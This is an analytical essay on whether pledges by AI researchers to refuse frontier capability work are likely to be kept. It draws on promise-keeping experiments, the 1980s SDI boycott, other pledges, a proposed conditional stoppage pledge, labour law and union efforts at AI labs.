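Glover admitted that side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job may do nobody any good by refusing, and Glover thought he should then accept the argument and take the job. Glover rejected the principle he named after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, whose Nobel lecture urged people to let falsehood come into the world, if it must, but not through them. He admired people who live by this principle, but thought that admiring their character didn't mean agreeing with what they do. If the traveller in Williams's other example said that he couldn't bring himself to shoot, we would see a good trait that had too strong a hold on him, but we would think much less of him if he said that he had read Williams and was protecting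 his integrity.

Glover added, half joking, that when the argument that refusing makes no difference succeeds, it may be better not to publicise it. This is a problem for AI labs because if a thousand worried researchers all believe that others will do the work, they may all take the jobs, and each can then cite the other 999 as proof. Some of the evidence that refusing is useless comes from people who took the jobs because they already believed it was.

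### Taking part in a shared harm

A person can also object to capability work without claiming that her refusal changes the outcome, and without putting her own integrity first. In Todd's example, a hitman is about to shoot someone. It is still wrong to shoot the victim just before he does, even though the victim would have died anyway.

Parfit (1984) discussed a case in *Reasons and Persons* in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Each shooter can say that his own shot made no difference. Parfit thought that an act can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Researchers who together build a dangerous system would be in a similar position.

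But if a second team is waiting to take over, the harm would happen even if the whole first team refused, so the first team's effect on the outcome can't explain why it is to blame. Someone who still blames the first team has to argue that its members are responsible because they knowingly took part. Most people judge a getaway driver this way and wouldn't excuse him because the robbers could have called another driver.

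Both comparisons assume that the project is wrong, which lab employees dispute. Many of them think that a careful lab at the frontier makes a catastrophe less likely, so they see themselves as helping to prevent a robbery. Also, if any foreseeable contribution makes a person complicit, a pledger who does safety research may be complicit too. The researchers who developed RLHF contributed to products that sped up the race, and a safety researcher outside the labs may publish a method that the labs use next year. The charge of complicity seems fairest against people who believe that the work is too dangerous to do and do it anyway.

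### What a promise adds

A pledger's promise gives her a reason to refuse even if someone else will do the work. In the keeping condition, r reduces H, the value she puts on preventing the harm, but not P, the value she puts on keeping her word. If the professor became convinced that r was 1, his reasons to keep the pledge would fall from $350,000 to $150,000, and he would break it because his reasons for doing so are worth $300,000. He would still keep it if he valued his word at $250,000 or more instead of $100,000.

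He also has less excuse than someone who never promised. He presumably knew when he signed that other people could do the work, so he has no new reason to break his word unless something has changed. A person who signed in 2023, for example, could hardly have predicted what agents would be able to do three years later, and might reasonably ask the people she made the promise to whether they still want her to keep it. If she promised only herself, she has nobody to ask and can more easily excuse herself from it.

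Others may have relied on a researcher's pledge. A colleague may have signed because she did, or turned down an offer of his own. Glover thought that unfairness matters when one person's slacking makes others work harder, as when one of several people pushing a car stops. He saw nothing unfair in skipping a vote, because that makes voting no harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) notes that a person who cares about fairness may object to the slacking even if it burdens nobody. On that view, a pledger who takes $1 million from a lab while her colleagues keep refusing has treated them unfairly, even if they never find out.

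A strict consequentialist has reasons to keep promises too. The philosopher D. H. Hodgson argued that people who always did whatever had the best consequences couldn't rely on each other's word, since each would expect the others to tell the truth only when it was useful. Peter Singer replied that the danger of losing this trust is a reason to be truthful. Restraint pledges depend on the same trust. If the first few signers to receive large offers accept them because they decide they are replaceable after all, people will have little reason to believe later pledges. Signers who hold firm also make it easier for colleagues to act together, which could make all of them less replaceable.

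Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* observes that people mostly use this argument when they would gain from the act or lose by refusing. If a pledger's estimate of r rises from 50% to 90% in the week that a lab offers her $1 million, the offer is the most likely cause. She could guard against this by writing down her estimate when she signs the pledge, along with the evidence that would change it, and showing both to a friend who has no stake in the answer.

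## Evidence on whether people keep their word when breaking it pays

Nobody has followed a group of AI researchers who promised not to do capability work and counted how many kept the promise. The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from laboratory games, pay in jobs that people consider immoral, and pledges that scientists and donors have made about other things. In most of these cases, either people had little to gain by breaking their word or nobody checked whether they did.

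### Promises to strangers over a few dollars

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to play a trust game. Player A could stop the game, which in the basic version gave both players $5. If A continued, player B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and give A a five-in-six chance of $12. If A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or the dice roll had been unlucky. In some sessions B could first send A a written message, and about half of the Bs used it to promise to cooperate.

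Of the 48 Bs who promised, 38 (79%) kept their word. Of the 43 who could have promised but didn't, only 14 (33%) cooperated. Some of this difference is probably because trustworthy people may be more willing to promise. But promising also seems to have changed what people did. Only 34% of Bs cooperated in the sessions without messages, compared with 57% in the sessions where B could send one. If everyone who kept a promise would have cooperated anyway, the overall rate would have stayed at about 34%.

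Charness and Dufwenberg explained this with guilt. Suppose B thinks that A puts the chance of his cooperating at t. A then expects to receive $10 × t on average, and B feels guilty in proportion to that sum if he leaves A with nothing. Cooperating costs him $4, so if g measures how strongly he feels guilt, he cooperates when

10 × g × t > 4

If t is 0.4, g has to be more than 1. If a promise raises t to 0.8, he needs to feel only half as much guilt, so g has to be more than 0.5. On this account, P, which is what a pledger loses by breaking her word, depends partly on what other people expect of her. If everyone assumed that AI researchers would drop their pledges once the money was good enough, signers would feel less guilty about dropping them.

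People may also want to keep their word whatever anyone expects. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated this motive from the wish to meet others' expectations, using 192 students in Jena, Germany. The students chatted in pairs before they knew which of them would decide how to divide the money, the same choice B had but in euros. After the chat, Vanberg gave half the deciders a new partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, but the new partner didn't know about the switch. A switched decider therefore often faced someone who expected cooperation because of another student's promise.

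In one experiment, participants who had made a promise and still had the same partner cooperated 73% of the time. Those switched to a new partner who had received someone else's promise cooperated 54% of the time, about as often as people who had promised nothing. Participants thought both kinds of partner expected much the same of them, so guilt over disappointing someone can't explain the gap. Later experimenters varied the partners' expectations directly and found that these matter too, so people probably keep promises both because they gave their word and because they don't want to disappoint someone.

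Vanberg's students seem to have felt bound only to the person they had promised. Someone who signs a restraint pledge on a website has usually promised nobody in particular, and she might feel more bound if she had promised five colleagues by name. The wording may matter too. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let players send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and the players behaved much as they did when they couldn't communicate at all. Signing a text that someone else wrote seems more like sending a ready-made promise than writing one in her own words, although a public signature also puts the signer's reputation at risk.

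Reputation can't fully explain why people keep promises in these games. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reran the original game with a double-blind procedure designed to remove any concern about what an onlooker might think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original.

The main weakness of all this evidence is that the temptation was small. A player gained $4 or €4 by breaking a promise, and Vanberg paid for only one round in eight, so breaking a promise in his experiment was worth 50 cents on average. Even so, more than a quarter of his promisers who had kept the same partner broke their word.

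### Larger prizes on television

The two finalists on each episode of the British game show *Golden Balls* played for a jackpot that averaged more than $20,000. Each secretly chose to split it or steal it. If both split, they shared the money. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) found that about 53% of finalists chose to split, although stealing could never leave them with less money than splitting. Those who had explicitly promised to split were more likely to do so.

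Contestants were especially cooperative over jackpots that looked tiny by the show's standards, even if the sum would have mattered to them in ordinary life. If AI researchers think the same way, someone who keeps reading about $300 million packages may find a $1 million offer easier to refuse than she would have in 2017. But a game show is a poor model of a career, because the finalists knew that bluffing was part of the entertainment and they chose only once, whereas a pledger may have to refuse offers for decades.

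### Who takes the jobs that others refuse

Some people avoid work they think is wrong even though they have made no promise to. Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, studied what this costs them by combining data on graduates' salaries, jobs, courses and grades with ratings of how socially responsible each job was. Graduates in the more responsible jobs earned substantially less than similar graduates in other jobs, according to IZA World of Labor's *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*. Frank also asked students to choose between similar jobs, such as writing advertisements for a cancer charity or for a cigarette brand. Most preferred the charity and said they would need thousands of dollars a year more to switch. The choices were hypothetical, so the students may have overstated their scruples.

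Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, combined Swiss wage records with ratings of how immoral people considered various industries, including tobacco, weapons and lending. Hourly wages were 7.4% to 14.8% higher in industries rated one standard deviation more immoral, depending on which industries and raters the researchers used. They controlled for age, experience and much else, but these industries could still differ in other ways that affect pay.

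Their first laboratory experiment removed most of those differences. In it, 240 students competed for work as advisers. Some could earn money by recommending a good option to a client. Others had to tell the client that the best option was the one in ten that gave the client nothing and reduced a donation for children's malaria treatment. The researchers had already tested which students would lie about a die roll for money, and treated those who did not lie as having stronger moral concerns.

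Nearly everyone wanted the honest job. Students with weaker concerns volunteered for the dishonest job 91% of the time, and those with stronger concerns did so 62% of the time. The honest job paid around 3 Swiss francs per round, and the dishonest one paid about 2.6 francs more. This pay difference lasted all 15 rounds, even though the students who abstained could see after each round what the others had earned.

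Over a fifth of the students with stronger concerns never asked for the dishonest job in any round. This group abstained 38% of the time on average, and if each student had decided afresh each round with that probability, fewer than one in a million would have abstained 15 times in a row. So refusal seems to be a fairly stable trait in some people, which is encouraging if labs make repeated offers. But one refusal doesn't show that someone has the trait, since Andrew Tulloch refused Meta for only a few months.

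If a job pays $20,000 a year more than people's best alternatives, those who would give up less than that to avoid it will take it, and the rest will turn it down. Economists call this sorting. It makes it hard to tell what a pledge achieves, because the people most willing to promise not to do a job are often those who wouldn't have taken it anyway.

Suppose 50 researchers sign a restraint pledge. Without it, 45 of them would have turned down the labs anyway and five would have accepted. If three of those five keep their word, 48 of the 50 signers (96%) have complied, but the pledge has changed the behavior of only three (6%). To measure that effect, a study would have to compare the signers with similar people who never had the chance to sign.

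Sorting also affects who works at the labs. People who thought capability work was wrong may never have applied, so the current staff asked to pledge may be those who object to it least. The sorting is incomplete, since Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon both joined labs and later risked or gave up a lot of equity. Many lab employees also think their work does good. The Swiss wage premium is far too small to explain a lab salary five times what a nonprofit pays.

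### Refusing a job that someone else will fill

In their second experiment, Schneider and colleagues tested whether people still refuse harmful work when refusing can't reduce the amount of it. They put 354 students in a market where four jobs were always filled, by a computer if necessary. In the harmful version, a worker sent out a false statement about gun deaths and moved donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which most of the students disapproved of. The worker could pay a small fee to move less money. A student who cared only about outcomes should therefore have wanted the job, to limit the damage.

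People with stronger moral concerns were still less likely to apply for the harmful job, which again paid more. They applied 79% of the time, compared with 97% for the others. One student left the room and gave up her earnings rather than take part, although she knew the final donations would be the same either way. Like George in Bernard Williams's example, she seems to have objected to doing the work herself.

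This suggests that a pledger may keep her pledge even if she becomes convinced that a lab will replace her. The results also support the worry that when people with stronger moral concerns stay away, more of the work goes to people who are less likely to limit the harm. Across the harmful and beneficial versions of the job, hired workers with stronger concerns paid the fee to do the more moral thing 40% of the time, compared with 16% for the others.

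### The boycott of Star Wars research

The largest pledge by scientists to refuse a type of research was made in the 1980s against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. President Ronald Reagan proposed it in 1983, and critics called it Star Wars. Its office for university research began recruiting in early 1985, received some 3,000 inquiries and called the response "immediate and overwhelming". Scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois answered the recruitment drive with a pledge. According to the American Physical Society, signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and said they hoped to persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting the programme.

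By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses and a third of Harvard's physicists had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). At Princeton, 75% of the physics faculty and 60% of the mathematics faculty had signed, NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* reported. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today. The signers included the Nobel laureates Philip Anderson, Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, Carlo Rubbia and Steven Weinberg. Among professors in the country's top 20 physics departments, 57% had signed, according to a 1986 item reprinted in Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*. In the departments that a British version reached, 545 of the 1,051 scientists signed, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*.

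These are remarkable numbers, but most signers probably risked much less than an AI researcher would. They refused one source of research money and kept their jobs, salaries and right to apply for other grants. An astrophysicist had little prospect of SDI funding anyway, but a laser researcher could be making a real sacrifice. The Scientist's *So They Say* described the programme's attractions as difficult problems in physics, funding, and a clear conscience because the weapons were defensive.

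The SDI office doesn't seem to have run short of researchers. It received 3,000 inquiries, and although an inquiry isn't a contract, that gave it plenty of people to choose from. About 90 scientists, including the physicist John Wheeler, joined a committee supporting the research, according to Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics*. Most of the programme's money went to companies and government laboratories, which a pledge by university scientists hardly affected. Critics of SDI didn't start a separate petition for staff there until 1986.

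Nobody seems to have counted how many signers kept the pledge. A count would have been fairly easy to make, because scientists normally name their funders when they publish.

The boycott's effect is also impossible to isolate, because cost, technical failures and the end of the Cold War counted against SDI too. *Discursive Choices*, a history by Rebecca Slayton, looks at how the scientists moved between scientific criticism and politics. The pledge probably mattered most in politics, where the organisers wanted Congress to see that much of the profession rejected the programme. Congress repeatedly gave SDI less than Reagan asked for, but it still spent billions of dollars a year on the programme, which lasted until the Clinton administration renamed it and scaled it back in 1993.

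Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared the signers' concern about SDI's goals but warned against restraining university research and putting pressure on colleagues. In a department where three-quarters of the staff have signed, a junior physicist may sign because she is afraid not to. She might keep the pledge while her seniors are watching and drop it when she moves to another university.

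### The pledge against autonomous weapons

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge. More than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed it by the launch, including Google DeepMind, its founders and Elon Musk. They promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of weapons that kill without a human decision.

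This pledge is probably the closest large precedent for a restraint pledge in AI, since individuals promised to abstain from a kind of technical work whatever other people did. Armed forces have spent far more on AI and drones since then, so the signers have had more chances to break it, but nobody seems to have published research on whether they did. Many of the signers were academics who were never likely to build weapons, so even if nobody broke the pledge, that might mostly reflect who chose to sign.

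Checking whether signatories kept their pledge would be difficult in any case. Suppose an engineer signs, then writes software that lets a drone recognise and follow a vehicle, and a soldier has to approve every strike. She hasn't built a lethal autonomous weapon, but her customer may be able to remove the approval step by changing a few lines of code. Whether she has helped to build one then depends on what someone else does after she has moved to another project.

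In 2018 Google also published principles that ruled out using its AI in weapons, and in February 2025 it dropped that commitment. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the pledge, co-wrote the post explaining the new principles. This didn't break the pledge, because a company can do a great deal of military work without building lethal autonomous weapons.

### A tenth of income for life

Giving What We Can, a charity founded in Oxford in 2009, asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities until they retire. More than 10,000 people have done so. Like researchers who pledge not to do capability work, they have to choose every year to keep making a sacrifice. Members can record their gifts on the charity's website, but nobody audits them, and members can resign.

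In the mid-2010s the charity estimated that roughly 5% of members left or stopped responding each year. If that rate continued, about 60% would remain after ten years and 36% after twenty. The true losses may be smaller, because the least committed members probably leave early. These figures don't measure how many people kept the promise, since someone who ignores the charity's emails may still be giving 10% and someone who stays on the list may have stopped.

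A donation pledge also costs much less than a restraint pledge. A nonprofit researcher on $200,000 gives $20,000 a year, one-fortieth of the $800,000 she would give up by refusing an ordinary lab offer. Her donation also shrinks if her income falls, while the gap between current pay and a lab offer is widest for people in badly paid jobs. A researcher can't undo a year of capability work the way a donor can make up for a missed year by giving double the next.

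### Large offers and loose wording

The table compares how much people could gain by breaking a promise, as a percentage of what they would have if they kept it.

| Case | Gain from breaking the promise | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | 11% | Roughly 5% a year left or went silent |
| Charness and Dufwenberg's game | 40% | 79% of promisers cooperated |
| Vanberg's game, same partner | 40% | 73% of promisers cooperated |
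| *Golden Balls*, if the other player splits | 100% | About 53% of all finalists split |
| Ordinary lab offer to a nonprofit researcher | 400% | No data |

People kept their word less often as the temptation grew, but these cases differ in too many other ways to predict what would happen at 400%. In dollars, the lab offer is 200,000 times as large as the gain in the Santa Barbara game. The share of students who kept their word, three-quarters, is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of AI researchers who would keep a pledge.

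Some broken promises are much easier to see than others. In Schneider's experiments, everyone in a market could see each worker's photograph and whether she had taken the job, but in the second experiment they couldn't see whether she had paid to limit the harm. Similarly, colleagues will soon hear that an AI researcher who signed a pledge has joined a frontier lab, but they may never learn what she works on there. A signer who stays in her job at a lab can break her pledge without any visible change.

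Peers can make promises last longer. In a Norwegian experiment that IZA World of Labor describes, people in groups of three could keep money or share it with the group. Before playing, each person chose between a group whose members got a 50-kroner bonus and one where the same sum went to the Red Cross. Sharing collapsed quickly in the bonus groups and stayed high in the Red Cross groups. Letting people sort themselves this way can help a pledge, because those who have given something up to join may trust each other more. But many people share only as long as others do, so a few early defections among signers could lead to more.

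The wording of a promise also matters, because people prefer to break promises they can later claim to have kept. In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) classified what finalists on *Golden Balls* told each other. Finalists who explicitly said they would split were more likely to do so than those who hinted at it or attached conditions. For example, a contestant who says "I'm not a greedy person" can steal the jackpot and still claim that the statement was true.

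A promise not to make AI more dangerous has the same loophole. If a lab offers a researcher a job making its models more reliable, she can decide that reliable models are safer and accept with a clear conscience, even if the lab mainly wants the models to work longer without supervision. A physicist who had promised only to avoid dangerous research could have used a similar excuse to work on SDI, given its appeal as a purely defensive programme.

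The SDI pledge was harder to reinterpret because it named a source of money, and a signer either took SDI funds or didn't. But a physicist could keep the pledge and still build the same laser with money from another Pentagon office. A restraint pledge that only lists forbidden employers has the same gap. Researchers could close much of it by promising to avoid both the listed employers and the kind of work the pledge describes, though they would then have to turn down some harmless jobs.

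## Pledges that take effect only when enough colleagues sign

However carefully a pledge defines the forbidden work, a researcher who keeps it alone gives up a lot of money and probably slows AI very little. A conditional pledge is meant to reduce both problems. The main plan for one among AI researchers is the May 2026 proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*

### How the proposal would work

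The plan starts with a survey asking lab staff which version of the pledge, if any, they would sign. In the draft wording, if at least N employees of each frontier lab sign, every signer will stop advancing AI models for at least K months. Signers could take a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and refuse everything except safety projects.

Signers would use their real names on a secure website and prove which lab employs them. The site would publish a running count for each lab, such as 27 at one and 98 at another, without naming the labs. Signers could see the trigger approaching and make plans. Once every lab reached N, the site would publish the names and the stoppage would begin. A signer could withdraw if her circumstances changed, and the author thinks anyone who leaves her lab should do so.

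Verification may be the weakest step. An employer may be able to see a confirmation message sent to a work address, and the author doubts that any method is free of risk. Proof of employment also doesn't show whether signers are sincere or what they work on. A lab could ask ten loyal employees to sign and then keep working, so that only 40 people stopped when 50 were expected to. Fifty recruiters, less than 1% of Anthropic's staff, could meet a threshold of 50 without any researcher stopping work.

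By early December 2026, no results from such a survey and no site collecting signatures had turned up. The author expects the survey to need approval from a research ethics board, so whoever runs it would probably need a partner such as a university.

The author argues that the counts would be useful even if they never reached the threshold, because they would show how many people were willing to give something up. But how much a signature shows depends on how close the count is to the threshold. Someone who signs when only three of the required 50 people have signed risks almost nothing, while the fiftieth signer shows much more resolve because she may set off the stoppage. People may therefore start to hesitate just as the count gets close. The author also thinks a failed pledge would be evidence that the industry can't regulate itself, but a government could just as easily conclude that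 researchers aren't very worried.

### What changes when people stop together

A signer risks little before the pledge takes effect unless her name leaks, and even afterwards she gives up less than she would by resigning. If she earns $1 million a year at a lab and stops work for three months without pay, she loses $250,000. Resigning to take the $200,000 nonprofit job from the earlier examples would cost her $800,000 in the first year alone.

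Researchers should also be harder to replace, at least for a few months. A lab that loses one researcher can hire another from a rival. If 50 people at every lab stopped in the same week, the rivals would be short of staff too, and few outsiders could learn the work before the stoppage ended. AI agents could still do some of the work.

These changes can alter her decision. Suppose stopping would cost her $250,000. She would also give up $250,000 to prevent the harm of three months' capability work, and she values keeping her word at $100,000. If she stops alone and r is 0.8, stopping is worth $150,000 to her, well below its cost. If everyone stops and r falls to 0.3, stopping is worth $275,000 to her, and she keeps the pledge.

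The example probably overstates how effective a temporary stop is, because she can do the postponed work when she returns. If the labs later made up half of the lost progress, her reasons would be worth only about $190,000 and she would defect. The author hopes that safety researchers and governments would use the time well, and much of the value of a short stoppage depends on whether they do.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* argues that everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each player also does better by racing when everyone else has stopped. A conditional pledge can't do much about that, because a signer with those preferences would break it as soon as it took effect. It can help people who would willingly stop if they were sure enough others would too. Nobody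 knows how many lab researchers are like this, which is a good reason to run the survey.

Some critics think people should stop without waiting for anyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argued that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. On that view, a conditional pledge can become a respectable excuse to keep working until enough colleagues sign, which may never happen.

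Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggested a middle course in which a company pauses alone and resumes training if nobody follows. He also doubted that companies would find it easier to agree to a conditional pause, since they would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. Researchers' conditional pledges have the advantage of depending on a count of signatures, which is less ambiguous. But once the stoppage began, signers would still have to judge whether people at other labs had really stopped.

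### Winning back six people

Suppose a pledge takes effect only when at least 50 people at each lab have signed, and 55 have signed at one lab. If six of them withdraw before the pledge takes effect, that lab's count falls to 49 and nobody at any lab has to stop.

If the six change their minds after the trigger, what happens next depends on wording that the proposal leaves open. If the pledge binds everyone for the full K months, 49 people at that lab would still be out. If it binds them only while at least 50 stay out, those 49 could go back, and perhaps so could everyone at the other labs.

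OpenAI's retention bonuses reached $1.5 million in 2025, and six of that size would cost $9 million. Nobody seems to have estimated what a stoppage would cost, but OpenAI's revenue that year averaged about $1.1 billion a month. If a stoppage by 55 people cost a lab of that size a tenth of one month's revenue, or $110 million, the lab could offer each of the six up to $18 million and still save money. The signer in the example above would go back for much less, since her reasons for stopping exceed the cost by only $25,000.

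Spare signers make this harder. The table assumes a threshold of 50 and bonuses of $1.5 million.

| Signers at the lab | People to win back | Share of signers | Cost of bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | $1.5 million |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | $9 million |
| 75 | 26 | 35% | $39 million |
| 100 | 51 | 51% | $76.5 million |

A stoppage by 100 people would also do more damage than one by 55, so the lab might still be willing to pay $76.5 million. The lab's bigger difficulty is finding enough people who will accept. With 55 signers, it needs only the tenth who are easiest to tempt, but with 100 it needs half, and some may refuse at any price, like the students in the earlier experiment who never asked for the dishonest job.

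Secrecy also makes it more expensive for a lab to buy off signers. If the 55 signers are anonymous among 1,000 researchers and the lab hands out bonuses at random, it has to pay about 109 people to reach six signers. At $1.5 million each, the bonuses would total $164 million, more than the stoppage would cost. The lab could require everyone who takes the money to keep working for the next six months, but that wouldn't limit the bonuses to signers, because people who never signed would accept those terms too.

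Secrecy protects signers only until the pledge takes effect, when their names become public and the lab learns whom to contact. Until then, it also makes withdrawing easy, because nobody knows the signer promised anything. A rule against withdrawing once 40 people have signed might help, but it would make some people slower to sign.

### Dismissal and visas

A three-month stoppage costs the researcher $250,000 only if she still has her job at the end. If the lab dismisses her and she then takes the $200,000 nonprofit job, she loses $850,000 in the first year. With a 50% chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $550,000.

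Labs can't easily spare their best researchers, which gives those researchers leverage they have used without stopping work. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that OpenAI's president dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some of the company's researchers had criticised. Employees also told her they had helped move OpenAI away from resisting regulation. But OpenAI has since fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, an accusation they dispute. Losing 55 researchers at once would hurt a lab far more than losing three, so signers should be safer in a large group, provided the group holds together.

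Foreign researchers have more to fear from dismissal. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States got their education elsewhere, according to figures cited in the proposal, though some are now citizens or permanent residents. Taking part in a strike doesn't by itself end an H-1B worker's legal status. But if her lab dismisses her at the start of a three-month stoppage, her 60 days to find a new sponsor will run out before the stoppage ends. In Britain, an employer normally has to stop sponsoring a foreign worker who takes more than four weeks of unpaid leave in a year, unless the leave is for a lawful strike.

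### When a walkout has legal protection

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who stop work together over their own pay or conditions, even if they have no union. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven machinists whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing workshop.

A walkout over what a product might do to the public has a weaker claim to legal protection. In 2004 the board that enforces the act ruled against nursing-home staff who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline, because they had complained on behalf of the residents and not themselves. AI researchers could argue that a catastrophe would kill them too, but everyone shares that danger, and no court seems to have tested the argument. They might have a stronger case if they objected to the automation of AI research, which threatens their own jobs.

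Even protected strikers go without pay, and an employer can usually hire permanent replacements, though it must offer the strikers suitable vacancies later. Strikers have a stronger right to return if they are protesting against an employer's unfair labour practices. In September, some 14,000 security guards at the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies authorised a strike over unfair labour practices, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). The guards work for staffing agencies.

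The act excludes supervisors, which could leave out many senior researchers. It also generally doesn't protect people who come to work and refuse only some of their duties. So the mildest option in the proposal, turning up and working only on safety, might be one of the easiest for a lab to punish.

British law requires more preparation, because a union has to hold a ballot and give notice. People who walked out on the day a website's count reached 50 would have little protection. The dispute must also be wholly or mainly about matters such as the staff's own terms of employment. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup Final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it could have been one if the staff had asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts.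 A later judge doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into a trade dispute so easily, and Parliament narrowed the definition of a trade dispute in 1982.

### Unions at the labs

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are asking for something close to what Denning described. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that they want an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, as well as an independent ethics body and an end to work for the US and Israeli militaries. In a vote of Communication Workers Union members there, 98% supported seeking union recognition. The wider campaign included plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as the Gemini assistant.

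Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks, according to *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (Alliance News, 2026). By December a vote among the 1,200 London staff was close. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that management was arguing staff could bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. British law does limit compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays, but Google could agree to discuss more, and staff can lawfully strike over more subjects than Google must negotiate. Another union, Prospect, can now recruit at Google's UK offices under a new right of access, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

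The DeepMind campaign is mainly about military uses of AI, not the pace of its development. But a broad right to refuse work could also cover capability research, which would let researchers keep a pledge not to do it without resigning. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts, and that this might be enough to start a union movement there. It would start from a small base, since only 3.7% of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to unions.

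A contributor to *What if AI safety employees unionised* pointed out that people who resign lose their bargaining power with their employer, and that unvested shares make a threat to resign hard to believe. Union members who strike instead remain employees and can ask for something in return for going back. *Unions for AI safety* suggests coordinated strikes across companies and countries. In Britain, though, staff at each lab would need a dispute with their own employer, because sympathy strikes have no legal protection.

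A reader of that post objected that workers often act to protect their own safety but much less often over harms such as pollution, and that labs might stop hiring people who seemed likely to slow them down. Such hiring would also be a problem for pledges, because a lab that rejects applicants who worry about AI will have fewer potential signers each year.

### Rivals who carry on

Two of the proposal's seven labs, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are in China, where signers might face worse than losing their jobs. If the pledge requires 50 signers at each lab, the Chinese government could block it by frightening employees at either company out of signing. If the pledge leaves out both companies, their researchers can keep doing capability work while those at the other labs stop.

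Every additional lab also makes the pledge less likely to take effect. If each lab had an independent 80% chance of reaching the threshold, the chance that all seven would reach it would be only 21%. Without the two Chinese labs, it would be 33%. Any one lab could block the pledge by keeping its count low, so the lab with the least committed signers would probably decide the outcome.

A reader of the proposal estimated that the labs he considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind the leaders. If the leading labs stopped all work for three months, those rivals could overtake them at the low end of that range, but would still be two months behind at the high end. In practice, 50 absences would slow a lab without stopping it, so it would lose less ground and the world would gain less time. A year-long stoppage would require the trailing labs to take part. The same reader suspected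 that progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that labs still need their researchers, but agreed that researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact.

### The biologists who gave up mirror life

The moratorium on mirror life inspired the author. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

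The biologists showed real restraint, but they gave up much less than AI researchers would by stopping work. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so no company had a product that depended on them and nobody was offering $1 million a year to continue. They could keep their jobs and equipment, and move on to ordinary synthetic cells or individual mirror molecules. Few other people had the skills to replace them. What they had to avoid was also much clearer than "capability work", since a living cell built from mirror-image molecules is hard to mistake for anything else.

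Biologists could still come under financial pressure to break the moratorium. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, which makes them promising as drugs, and mirror bacteria might one day manufacture them cheaply. If a drug company offered Adamala's former students a fortune to build the bacteria, their answers would be much better evidence about AI researchers than any refusal the biologists have made so far.

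## What employers and funders can do to make a pledge affordable

The biologists who gave up work on mirror life kept their jobs and equipment, but an AI researcher who stops doing capability work may lose both unless someone helps her. This help is the backing term, B, in the keeping condition.

A researcher's own lab could usually make her pledge affordable at the least expense. Suppose she earns $1 million a year training new models and wants to study how to monitor them instead. If the lab moves her to a safety team on the same terms, she keeps her salary, her unvested shares and her access to its chips, so she gives up very little by keeping the pledge. If she took a $200,000 nonprofit job instead, a donor would have to add $800,000 a year to match her pay, and still couldn't give her access to the lab's unreleased models.

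### The right to refuse a project

No frontier lab seems to have published a policy that lets researchers refuse capability work. Among large technology companies, Microsoft may have come closest in 2018, when some of its staff objected to its military contracts. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company would keep selling to the armed forces but would support employees who wanted to move to other projects. A transfer offer helps only when another team has a vacancy. The Google DeepMind staff in London who are seeking union recognition want an individual right to refuse work, which would be much stronger, but they hadn't won it by December.

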